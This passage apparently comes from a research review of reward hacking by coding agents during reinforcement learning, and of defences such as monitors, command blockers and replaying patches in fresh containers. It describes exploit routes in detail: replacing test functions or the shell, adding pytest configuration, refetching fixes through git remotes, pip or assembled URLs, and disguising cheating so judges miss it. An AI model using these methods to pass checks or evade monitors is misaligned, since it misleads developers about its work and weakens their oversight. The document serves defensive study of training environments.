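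Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so at that rate an attempt would occur about once every four steps. That was often enough for cheating to become the dominant behavior in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, or roughly 20,000 to 26,000 answers.

After 200 steps, the model cheated on 79% of new puzzles. On another 14%, it solved the puzzle correctly but still replaced the test function. The evaluation varied the name of the test function, so the model hadn't just memorised one name. A control model trained on the same puzzles without the loophole cheated on about 0%. This comparison is good evidence that training with the loophole caused the behaviour, although it covers only one small model and short puzzles.

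The experiment then tested ways to prevent the habit while leaving the loophole open. A monitor labelled each answer as cheating or honest. The training program either subtracted a penalty from the reward of a flagged answer or screened the answer out so that it had no direct effect on the update. One monitor got perfect labels by running the real tests, another was a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and a third was a language model judge. Each combination had three runs.

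| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | 0% cheating | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Language-model judge | Less cheating, but weaker coding | Two of three runs learned to cheat, and coding was weaker |

With perfect labels, the models also ended up better at coding than the control. But building a perfect monitor requires knowing about the loophole, and a builder who knows about it can usually close it. The imperfect monitors are closer to what a builder would have against an unknown flaw.

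Penalties worked better than screening, probably because they discourage cheating instead of just ignoring it. Even with perfect labels, screening kept correct answers that also tried to replace the test function, and those attempts became more common.

The penalty has to be large enough to allow for missed cases. A passing answer earned 3.5 points, 3 for correctness and 0.5 for its format, while a typical wrong answer earned 0.5. If the monitor catches a share *c* of the cheating answers and subtracts a penalty *P* from each, cheating earns an average of

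3.5 − *cP*.

The experiment used a penalty of *P* = 3. If a monitor caught 90% of cheating, cheating would still earn 0.8 points on average, more than an honest failure. One run with a 90% accurate monitor failed this way. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1. In general, cheating earns less than an honest failure only if *P* is greater than 3/*c*, where *c* is the share of cheating the monitor catches. A larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

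Wong and colleagues later found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting flaws in the probe or the judge. Monitors that gave the model more information about what they penalised suppressed cheating better, but models evaded them more often. Adding easier problems reduced cheating. This fits the pattern with leaked fixes, which also influence the model most on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

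Another approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that cheating is acceptable and removes it afterwards. The model is meant to associate cheating with the instruction and stop when it's gone. In the `run_tests()` experiment, results varied widely between runs. A prompt that explicitly described the loophole gave the best protection but also reduced coding performance the most.

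*Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained two other Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles with a writable test file, reports a clearer result. The models cheated in nearly 100% of attempts while the prompt described the loophole, and in almost none after the description was removed. Since both successes relied on describing the loophole, the method may offer less protection against a flaw that the builder hasn't found.

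Models don't always learn to cheat this quickly. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat on them very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry the habit from one problem to another. The `run_tests()` loophole was identical in all 992 puzzles, so the model needed to generalise much less. If that explains the difference, copies of one flaw from a template are easier to learn to exploit than the same number of unrelated flaws.

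### The same design in other benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of flaw in ten well-known agent benchmarks. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, find weaknesses and build a program that scores as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

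BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. In four of them, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the main flaw was wholly or partly poor separation between the agent and the grader. In two more, SWE-bench Verified and the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the grader relied on output that the agent could influence.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Poor separation was one of the less common flaws, but it tended to affect every task.

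Grading in a separate container isn't enough to prevent tampering. SWE-bench Verified's grader applies the agent's patch in a clean container and restores the known test files, but it keeps any other file that the patch adds. BenchJack used a patch to add a nine-line pytest configuration file that changed the reported results.

These scores measure what an attacker could do. Most models under test won't search a benchmark's code for weaknesses, but some tamper without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Among other methods, the models replaced parts of running programs.

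In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 terminal tasks from five collections and told models to look for ways to pass without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round of attacks, the researchers confirmed that 331 tasks (17.8%) were hackable. The rate ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the collections.

The published dataset contains 3,632 successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 2,243 of them (62%), the agent exploited weak tests by writing a program that passed them without any real logic, and didn't tamper with anything.

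| Type of tampering | Hacks | Share of all hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing programs, standard libraries or system tools | 428 | 11.8% |
| Changing shared files or other state that the grader relies on | 322 | 8.9% |
| Manipulating timers, counters or scores | 236 | 6.5% |

One hack can belong to several categories, so between 12% and 27% of the hacks involved at least one of these.

The two studies give different figures for what appears to be the same 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. BenchJack could exploit almost all of it, while *Terminal Wrench* lists 14 exploitable tasks, or 15.7%. The figures differ because BenchJack searched for a weakness in the shared grading system, and one was enough for every task. The hacks in *Terminal Wrench* are specific to individual tasks, and the models had to find them while working on them. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary agent would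 cheat.

Bercovich and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch the hacks afterwards. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the commands and their output. A monitor could therefore miss many cases of tampering by an agent that doesn't write out its reasoning.

### Replaying the patch in a fresh container

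The more reliable remedy is to grade the agent's work somewhere the agent has never been. For issue 212, the procedure would be:

1. Keep the hidden tests out of the agent's container while it works.
2. When the agent stops, extract its patch. Zhao and colleagues write this as *p* = diff(*R*₀, *R*ₜ), the difference between the repository at the start and at the end. Altered system tools and running processes aren't part of that difference, so they stay behind.
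3. Remove changes to test files and test configuration from the patch.
4. Discard the agent's container and start another from the original image.
5. Apply the patch, then put the official tests in place, so that the patch can't overwrite them.
6. Run the tests without network access and record the result outside the container.

Several recent systems use parts of this procedure. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks with images, discards each agent's container and applies its patch in a clean one with the network off. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, grades in a fresh container by default and restores the official tests. It also removes test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

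The table compares this procedure with restoring files in the agent's own container.

| What the agent changed | Restoring files in the same container | Replaying the patch in a fresh container |
|---|---|---|
| An existing test | Reverses the change | Reverses the change |
| A new configuration file in the repository | Removes it only if the cleanup covers that file | Removes it only if the patch filter covers that file |
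| The test runner or a system tool | Usually leaves the change | Leaves it behind |
| A process still running in the background | Leaves it running unless the grader stops it | Leaves it behind |
| Project code that interferes with the tests as it runs | Leaves the change | Leaves the change |

The extra container adds little time. In 3,699 LEGO-RL trials with OpenHands, setting up the sandbox took an average of 21.6 seconds, compared with 920 seconds for the whole trial, so a second setup of similar length would add about 2%. The slowest 1% of setups took more than four and a half minutes, but the training program can start other trials in the meantime. In LEGO-RL's comparison, ready-made images cut the median setup time from 36 seconds to about 1 second.

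A greater drawback is that some honest work is lost in the move. If the agent installed a package that its repair needs, the fresh container won't have it. If the repair requires a change to the test configuration, the filter removes that change. *Sandman* scores a patch 0 if the grader can't apply it, so a fault in extracting the patch could penalise a correct repair. *SWE-PolyVision* records failures to apply a patch separately from failed tests, so the builder can at least find such cases.

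*Sandman* also repeats the usual validation before training. In two SWE-bench Verified tasks, an empty patch passed, so an agent could have earned the reward by doing nothing. But this validation grades stored patches, so it doesn't test the step that extracts a patch from the agent's container.

Terminal tasks are harder to protect because there may be no patch to replay. If the result is a program or a document, a builder can copy the required files to a clean machine. But if the task is to configure a service, the grader has to inspect the agent's machine from outside or rebuild its state elsewhere, and both methods rely on something that the agent changed.

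The last row of the table is a problem even for ordinary bug fixes. The tests have to run the agent's code, and in Python they normally run it in the same process, where it can interfere with them. The `run_tests()` loophole was an example of this, as was the Astropy patch that looked for a test's name in the call stack. Running the project's code and the checks in separate processes would help, but it would require rewriting the many existing tests that import the project directly.

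Patching a shared design one exploit at a time has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. The original exploits almost never worked after the repairs, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

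Three rounds of repairs brought those four benchmarks below 10%, and two of them, OSWorld and WebArena, to zero, though zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the four benchmarks' better original designs, including stronger isolation. But they also list poor separation among the main flaws of SWE-Bench Pro, one of the four, so repairs can sometimes make up for a weak design.

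A separate grading sandbox doesn't stop every attack either. Rajan describes a system that grades in a separate sandbox and repeatedly attacks and repairs the tests. This system reduced Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. Repairs can also reopen the flaw. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) instructs the model that reviews proposed repairs to reject any that would copy the agent's files over the grader's.

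The fresh container is also only as trustworthy as its image. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which grades coding agents with two containers, found that some of its repaired images had rigged tests. The rigging apparently came from the repair work, since the agents under test weren't responsible. Some images changed a passing result on the original code to a failure, so the reference fix seemed to have repaired something. Others treated the reference fix differently from any other patch.

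This defeats the usual before-and-after validation, so *BOBA* also compares the files in each image with the base commit. It certifies the exact image the grader will use, rather than a recipe for rebuilding it.

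## What agents do after a leak is closed: Qwen3-Coder-Next and later measurements

Cleaning the history in OpenSWE didn't stop agents from copying fixes, because some downloaded the code from GitHub instead. Alibaba's Qwen team ran into the same problem while training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model with 80 billion parameters.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training several specialist models separately, then training one model to imitate them. The Qwen team trained the software engineering specialist with reinforcement learning, using open datasets such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench as well as environments it built itself. The team knew about the SWE-bench leak, so it removed remotes, branches and tags from the repositories.

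Later in training, agents tried to get the history back. Some used `git remote add` to reconnect the local repository to GitHub, while others used `git clone`, `curl` or similar tools. Removing a remote deletes only a saved address, so on issue 212 an agent could add spanlib's address as a new remote, fetch the missing commits and read the one marked "fixes #212".

### A blocker that reads commands

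The team didn't want to disconnect the containers, since agents also use the network to set up software, read documentation and install packages. It added a blocker that rejects any command containing both a link to a repository and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. The agent then receives a message saying which action the rule forbids. For spanlib, the rule would work like this:

| What the agent does | Effect of the rule |
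|---|---|
| Clones spanlib from its GitHub address | Blocks it |
| Downloads the pull request's changes with `curl` | Blocks it |
| Runs `pip download spanlib` | Allows it, because the command has no repository link |
| Runs a script that assembles the address from two pieces of text | Allows it, because the full link never appears |
| Fetches a dependency's sample data from GitHub with `curl` | Probably blocks it, though the agent may need the data |

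Without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the fix with various Git commands as it became more capable. When the agent was trained with the blocker, its average rollout grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team attributes to a new ability to work on long tasks. Team members also read rollouts and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

The two runs are good evidence that the blocker changed what the agent learned. The evidence that copying stopped is weaker, because the report doesn't give the number of rollouts the team read or the number of commands the rule rejected. Someone looking for GitHub links could also miss a fix the agent got through pip.

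*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which presents a training framework, reports that agents obtained the reference code in four ways during one training run: through Git history, `wget` or `curl`, pip, and Python's own networking libraries. The framework's developers disabled Git commands, hid the folder containing the repository's history, and allowed connections only to approved services. Agents can't get around the connection limit by rewording a command, because it checks where the connection goes. With these shortcuts blocked, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified still rose from 41.8% to 56.4%.

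### Why the next route grows

After one route is closed, a copied fix still gets a reward of 1, so training reinforces whichever remaining way of copying the model already tries occasionally.

A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how this happens. Let *q* be the share of attempts that use a particular approach, *s* the share of those attempts that pass, and *r* the pass rate over all attempts. Each training step then pushes the model towards that approach in proportion to

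*q*(*s* − *r*).

Suppose that on issue 212, an agent passes 90% of the time if it reads the fix in the history or clones the project, and 10% of the time if it works honestly. While the history contains the fix, 90% of attempts read it, 9% are honest and 1% clone the project. The overall pass rate is 83%, so cloning's pass rate is 7 percentage points above average. After the builder cleans the history, agents that search it find nothing and have to work honestly. The overall pass rate drops to 11%, while cloning still passes 90% of the time, which is now 79 points above average. Training therefore pushes agents towards cloning 11 times as strongly as before.

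Training still reinforces cloning only weakly at first, because only 1% of attempts clone the project, but the effect grows as cloning becomes more common. This may be why the Qwen team saw attempts to reconnect only in later stages. Training also does almost nothing to discourage searching the history, because a fruitless search takes only a few turns. That could help explain Gui's finding that released models still run such searches.

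*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) finds a similar pattern outside coding. It trains models in simulated systems of rules, such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and adds new rules to close the loopholes they exploit. Over 100 rounds in five environments, scores levelled off early but the models kept finding loopholes. Many of the new rules addressed the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, and exploitation continued unless a rule repaired the reward itself.

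*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that agents escalate when someone closes an easier route, and cites the Qwen case. The Qwen technical report supports a narrower claim. It describes attempts made after the team removed the remotes, but mentions no attempt to get around the blocker that followed.

### How often Qwen-Turbo took each route

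The Qwen team later counted these behaviours in another of its models, Qwen-Turbo. Its paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes leaks that exist in the environment before the agent starts, such as uncleaned history or an editable grader, from shortcuts that depend on the policy, meaning the model in training. Policy-dependent shortcuts begin when the agent decides to look for the answer elsewhere, so the team argues that cleaning the starting environment can't fully prevent them.

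The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because an agent that decides to download a fix also needs a network connection, which the builder controls.

The team had removed later commits and disconnected the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then labelled rollouts on the training tasks, 59.99% of which passed.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate (points) |
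|---|---|---|---|
| **Environment leaks** | | | |
| Tailoring the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Mining the repository history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| **Policy-dependent shortcuts** | | | |
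| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |

Some of these labels cover normal work. The evidence for history mining includes any use of `git log`, which developers run all the time, and `git grep`, which normally searches the current files. The examples of altering tests include an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a Django bug. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses a stricter detector. History commands only trigger a closer check, and the detector counts a hack if the agent requests the upstream fix over the network, or reads the fix through a hidden channel and submits a patch that reflects it. The 21.11% is therefore better read as an upper limit on attempts to find the fix in the history than as a rate of cheating.

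Rollouts with history mining passed 56.55% of the time, so the other rollouts must have passed about 60.9% of the time. The gap doesn't show that mining lowers the chance of success, because agents may search the history mainly when a task is hard. In this invented example, searching helps on every kind of task:

| Tasks | Rollouts that search | Pass rate with searching | Rollouts that don't search | Pass rate without searching |
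|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 80% | 900 | 75% |
| Hard | 400 | 45% | 600 | 40% |
| All | 500 | 52% | 1,500 | 61% |

Searching adds 5 points on both easy and hard tasks, but the rollouts that search do 9 points worse overall because most of them are on hard tasks. Training methods like Xiaomi's compare attempts at the same task, so they would reinforce searching in this example even though the overall correlation is negative.

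Searching may have helped the agents very little, since the team had removed later commits, but the correlation can't establish that. Nor does the higher pass rate for retrieved solutions establish how much retrieval helps. The table understates the benefit if agents look for a patch when they are stuck, and overstates it if patches are easiest to find for well-known projects whose bugs the model could fix anyway. Running the same tasks with these routes randomly opened or closed would give a fairer estimate.

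### A new habit or an old one

Training can reinforce cloning only if the model sometimes tries it. The first attempts may happen by chance, or the model may have learned the trick before reinforcement learning began.

Qwen3-Coder-Next may plausibly have learned to copy fixes before reinforcement learning, when the team trained it on rollouts from an older and larger Qwen model. The report lists filters for failed tasks and malformed tool calls but none for copied fixes.

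*Countdown-Code* shows that models can learn to cheat from a small number of examples. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat on its arithmetic puzzles. The researchers then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. These models still cheated in almost no attempts when reinforcement learning began, but most started to exploit the loophole within 100 steps, and two reached cheating rates of 80–90%. A low cheating rate at the start of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't rule out that a model learned to cheat in earlier training.

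How the models cheated may be a better clue. One model trained on the o4-mini solutions almost always rewrote the test file, a trick that also appeared in those solutions. A model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number instead. The first model had 7 billion parameters and the second 3 billion, so size could also explain the difference.

To find out where cloning comes from, a team could start several runs from the same model in cleaned containers and give the agents access to GitHub in only half of the runs. If clone attempts become more common only where they succeed, training is reinforcing them. If they are equally common in all runs from the first step, the model probably had the habit before these runs. Retraining the model without the earlier examples suspected of teaching cloning would show whether they led to the first attempts.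 Another run with the history left intact would show whether closing that route caused cloning to increase or whether it would have increased anyway.

Nobody seems to have published this whole comparison. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi counted commands such as `git log --all` while training Qwen3-32B in containers it hadn't cleaned. The counts track the behaviour within one run, but they don't show how many searches found a fix, and there is no matching run in clean containers.

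### Blocking, zeroing, penalising and telling

Blocking has the most direct effect because the agent never gets the fix, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by Thaman (2026) found that hardening test environments cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. That experiment evaluated finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen over a long training run. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies models that rewrite their own tests, acknowledges that restricting access to the tests is also generally simpler than intervening in the model's internal representations.

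Blocking may also keep the model from getting better at the shortcut. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the environment intercepted attempts to retrieve fixes and returned a warning, both when the model learned from examples and during reinforcement learning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction on Git commands, the model's score fell slightly. They think it had never learned to use the leak effectively. But the score would also have changed little if the test containers already had no fixes to retrieve.

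Setting the reward to zero helps when a block fails, and confirmed hacking stayed rare in the *MiMo-V2.6* runs that used this penalty. An agent that looks for a leaked fix, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its reward. This is fair to honest work, but it does little to discourage agents from searching.

Penalties can reduce the reward for attempting an exploit. In *The Verification Horizon*, a monitor checks each rollout for risky patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and penalises rollouts that match. A reviewing model regularly examines new rollouts and adds patterns that the monitor lacks. The table gives averages over three SWE-bench benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

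| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that the monitor flags | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Flagged rollouts that pass | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Unflagged rollouts that pass | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All rollouts that pass | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, as one would expect if the model had given up some successful shortcuts. The 20-point rise in unflagged passes could come from better honest work or from shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect, because the same monitor penalised the model and measured the result.

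Penalising attempts also requires narrow labels. About a fifth of Qwen-Turbo's passing rollouts were labelled as history mining. Penalising all of them would discourage a lot of ordinary debugging, so it makes more sense to penalise only clear cases, such as trying to fetch the pull request that fixed the bug.

In the `run_tests()` experiment, Wong and colleagues also tried penalties of half, one and two times the 3 points for a correct answer. Only the heavier penalties reduced cheating, as expected when the penalty has to make up for the cases the monitor misses. But when the largest penalty was scaled to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of the runs.

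The model may also learn to disguise its cheating. When a language model judged the answers, 29% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a judge. These explanations made the judge more likely to miss the cheating. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Checking the results with a second model is therefore less reliable than it seems. Rogero describes a similar risk, that training a model against monitors that read its reasoning can lead it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

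Predictable gaps appear to be the main problem. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the model had no pattern to exploit. The Qwen blocker's gap is predictable, since it would miss `pip download spanlib` every time.

Telling the agent which sources are off limits is easy, but the evidence that it works is poor. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which a model reward-hacked in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% after the instruction "Please do not cheat", and 70% after "Please do not reward hack". It rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had likely intended. In training, an instruction without enforcement could even backfire, because training reinforces the rollouts that ignore it and pass. A clear rule is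 still worth having, because an honest agent then knows what to avoid and reviewers have a definite standard for what counts as cheating.

For leaked fixes, the best-supported choice is to block access outside the sandbox, tell the agent which sources the block covers, and give no reward for copying that gets through. A builder who adds penalties also needs a measure that isn't used in the reward. A proxy's record of connections could work, because a reassuring comment in the code doesn't change which server the agent contacted.

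## How one template flaw reaches many separately trained models

A template flaw can give many models the same habit only if training turns the flaw into a habit and either the flaw or the habit spreads between developers. Experiments have measured this learning fairly well, but the spread is harder to document because developers rarely list every environment they trained on or every model whose outputs they used.

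### How a group of rollouts favours the shortcut

Both *MiMo-V2.6* and Zarov and colleagues describe training on groups of 16 rollouts per task. A rollout's advantage, its reward minus the group's average, determines whether the update encourages or discourages that rollout. The advantage normally applies to everything the model wrote in the rollout.

Suppose that 2 of 16 rollouts on issue 212 repair the parser honestly, 4 copy the fix from the repository history, and 10 fail. The average reward is 6/16, or 0.375. Each pass has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each failure has −0.375. The four copies receive two-thirds of the positive advantage (2.5 of 3.75 points).

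The update reinforces the shortcut even though the reward doesn't depend on how a rollout passed. If all 16 agents read parser.py, the six passes push that action up by 3.75 and the ten failures push it down by 3.75, so the two cancel. The four rollouts that print the fix from the history all pass, so that action gains 2.5 and loses nothing. Honest attempts gain 1.25 from their two passes and lose 3.75 from the ten failures, so the update makes them less likely overall.

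| Result of 16 rollouts | Average reward | Advantage of each pass | Shortcut's share of positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest passes, 4 shortcut passes | 0.375 | +0.625 | 67% |
| 4 shortcut passes | 0.25 | +0.75 | 100% |
| 2 shortcut passes | 0.125 | +0.875 | 100% |
| 14 honest passes | 0.875 | +0.125 | 0% |

When no rollout solves a task honestly, the rollouts that use the shortcut receive all of the positive advantage. Each pass also receives more advantage when passes are rare. The two copies in the third row receive a total of 1.75 points, as much as the 14 honest passes in the last row. If copies come mainly from hard tasks, as they may have in CodeWorld, their share of the positive advantage can exceed their share of the rewarded rollouts.

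Rewarding short solutions can strengthen the effect. Once enough attempts in a group pass, Xiaomi's method deducts reward from passing attempts that are much longer than others at the same task. Copying a fix usually takes less text than working one out, so honest attempts could lose reward for being longer than the copies. If each honest pass in the first row lost 0.2, the copies' share would rise from 67% to 74%. Xiaomi's grader should prevent this when it detects the copying, since it sets the copies' rewards to 0.

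### Why the filter keeps hard tasks that leak

Xiaomi and General Reasoning both discard groups in which all 16 rollouts get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of keeping a group is

1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

| Task | Chance that an attempt passes | Chance that the group is kept |
|---|---|---|
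| Too hard, no leak | 0% | 0% |
| Too hard, but 2% of attempts copy a leaked fix | 2% | 28% |
| Too hard, but 10% of attempts copy a leaked fix | 10% | 81% |
| Solved honestly half the time | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Solved honestly almost every time | 99% | 15% |

In another invented example, one template produces 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are too hard for the model and 100 are tasks it solves half the time. With clean containers, the filter would discard the 900 and train on the 100. If every container leaks the fix and 10% of attempts at the hard tasks copy it, about 733 of the 900 hard tasks pass the filter. They make up 88% of the remaining tasks, and every passing attempt at them copies the fix.

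The filter doesn't create the incentive to copy, because the groups it discards would not have changed the model. But if a training program replaces those groups with other tasks, leaky tasks will make up more of each batch. The filter stops keeping leaky tasks only when the model copies in nearly every attempt, which is too late to prevent the habit.

General Reasoning's sampler can add to this by repeating some tasks. It scores each task mainly by the size of the advantages in its latest group of attempts and gives priority to tasks with higher scores. A task that is too hard scores 0 unless a shortcut lets some attempts pass. This should matter little in very large sets, because the sampler goes through every new task before repeating any.

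### How a shared trick outgrows a local one

If a fifth of the 1,568 tasks in one of Xiaomi's training steps leaked their fixes through the repository history, about 314 groups could reinforce the same search of that history in a single update. The model would then be more likely to try that search on the next batch, including on tasks it had never seen. If the model instead found many small tricks, each group would reinforce a different one, and little of that learning would help on other tasks. For example, a stored answer for "1h 30m" earns reward only on issue 212.

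Builders can't always prevent a shared flaw by varying the tests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov built a set of tasks with different kinds of tests so that no single trick would work on all of them, but every test ran a command and counted exit code 0 as a pass. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120b learned to replace the system's command shell with a dummy program that always exits with 0. Kimi K2.5 also found a universal hack, but it didn't become the main way of cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run.

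A model can learn a trick that it rarely used before training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short prose and received a hidden reward bonus for using one particular word. The table shows how often that word appeared in stories about an ancient forest before training, and how soon half of the stories contained it.

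| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Training steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The three lowest rates are imprecise because they are consistent with only one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. But even the rarest word appeared in close to half of the stories after 100 steps. A longer run may be enough to make a shortcut common when it first appears in only one rollout in several hundred.

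The difficulty of the visible task also affected how quickly the model learned to use the bonus word. In a separate test, the model had to follow rules such as writing exactly five sentences without commas, and the bonus word was "silver". The word reached half of the answers after 38 steps when the visible reward required passing every check, which the model almost never did. It took 47 steps when only the easiest check counted, which the model always passed, and 77 steps when the reward was the average of seven checks, which the model could gradually improve.

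Prime Intellect concludes that hacking spreads fastest when the model has no other way to raise its reward, because it has either mastered the task already or finds it too hard. In one test, a new rule banning the letter "v" led the model to adopt the word "silver" more readily, even though the word broke the rule, because the ban made the visible task harder. Similarly, a stricter test could push a coding agent towards using a leak if the test made honest success much rarer.

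The bonus-word experiments differ from the coding case because using the word takes no searching and adds to the task reward instead of replacing the task. Also, when the reward is only 0 or 1 and every rollout solves a task honestly, exploiting a leak earns no extra reward. The experiments therefore support the argument about hard tasks more directly than the one about easy tasks.

### Developers reuse open environments

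Several models' developers say that they used the same families of open coding tasks.

| Model | Open families that its developer names |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SWE-smith |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench |
| Avalon-M1-Mini | SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2, Xiaomi's MiMo release |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash | SWE-rebench V2, SWE-Lego, Multi-SWE-bench, the *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* collection |

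The list covers only coding sets and isn't complete. Xiaomi also used tasks published by Prime Intellect, and it filtered the public tasks before adding them to its own.

Alibaba and General Reasoning both used SWE-Gym, and General Reasoning and Xiaomi both used SWE-rebench V2. Avalon-M1-Mini is also evidence that a flaw can spread from one company to another. General Reasoning's training environments included Xiaomi's coding tasks, some of which exposed their answers on the main branch. General Reasoning found and fixed the leak, but doesn't report whether its model had earned any reward from it.

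Two models trained on the same family didn't necessarily have access to the same shortcut, because their developers may have downloaded the containers at different times, rebuilt them, or cleaned them first. Alibaba, Xiaomi and General Reasoning all removed leaks, so the table shows where a flaw could have spread, but the flaw may not have changed every model listed. The published cases probably overrepresent careful teams, though, because developers who never looked for leaks have no findings to publish.

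Repackaging tasks can also introduce or remove a flaw. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect's report on the model of that name, describes software that runs tasks in the R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-bench formats. The software gets its containers from a registry of more than 20,000 images with the repositories already installed. Supporting these formats doesn't by itself mean that INTELLECT-3 trained on the original tasks.

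One mistake can affect a growing number of environments. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces the field from SWE-Gym, with a few thousand tasks, to SWE-Universe, which showed that automated construction can reach about a million.

Much less is public about the environments used to train most models. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, Devstral and several DeepSeek and MiniMax models among those trained extensively on software engineering data and environments, but doesn't identify the environments. If two of these models share a habit, it could come from environments they were both trained on or from the same mistake in separate environments. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has seen agents learn to exploit loopholes, which fits both explanations.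 Developers could make the first explanation testable by publishing the identifiers of the exact container images they used.

### Developers buy environments

Xiaomi, a large developer, says some of its coding tasks come from "licensed data vendors." In describing these sources, it doesn't name the vendors or say whether they sold the same tasks to anyone else. It also doesn't separate leaks in licensed tasks from leaks in other tasks, so readers can't use its account to trace a flaw in any model to a task that a vendor sold.

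If a vendor sells the same environments to several developers, a leak could spread just as it does through an open set. An exclusive licence would keep each task with one buyer, but might not stop the vendor from reusing the build script for the next customer. The two customers would then have different tasks with the same flaw.

Such a flaw would probably take longer to discover than one in an open set. Outsiders can't inspect the containers, and a buyer that repairs its own copy may not know who else has the tasks. The vendor is best placed to fix the problem because it can correct the script and send clean images to every customer.

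### Models learn from other models' outputs

Developers often have a new model imitate a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. A habit can spread this way to a model whose developer has never used the environment where the habit began. General Reasoning used examples from GLM-5.2, and Xiaomi trained its 9-billion-parameter model on 77.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) from a data set that MiMo generated.

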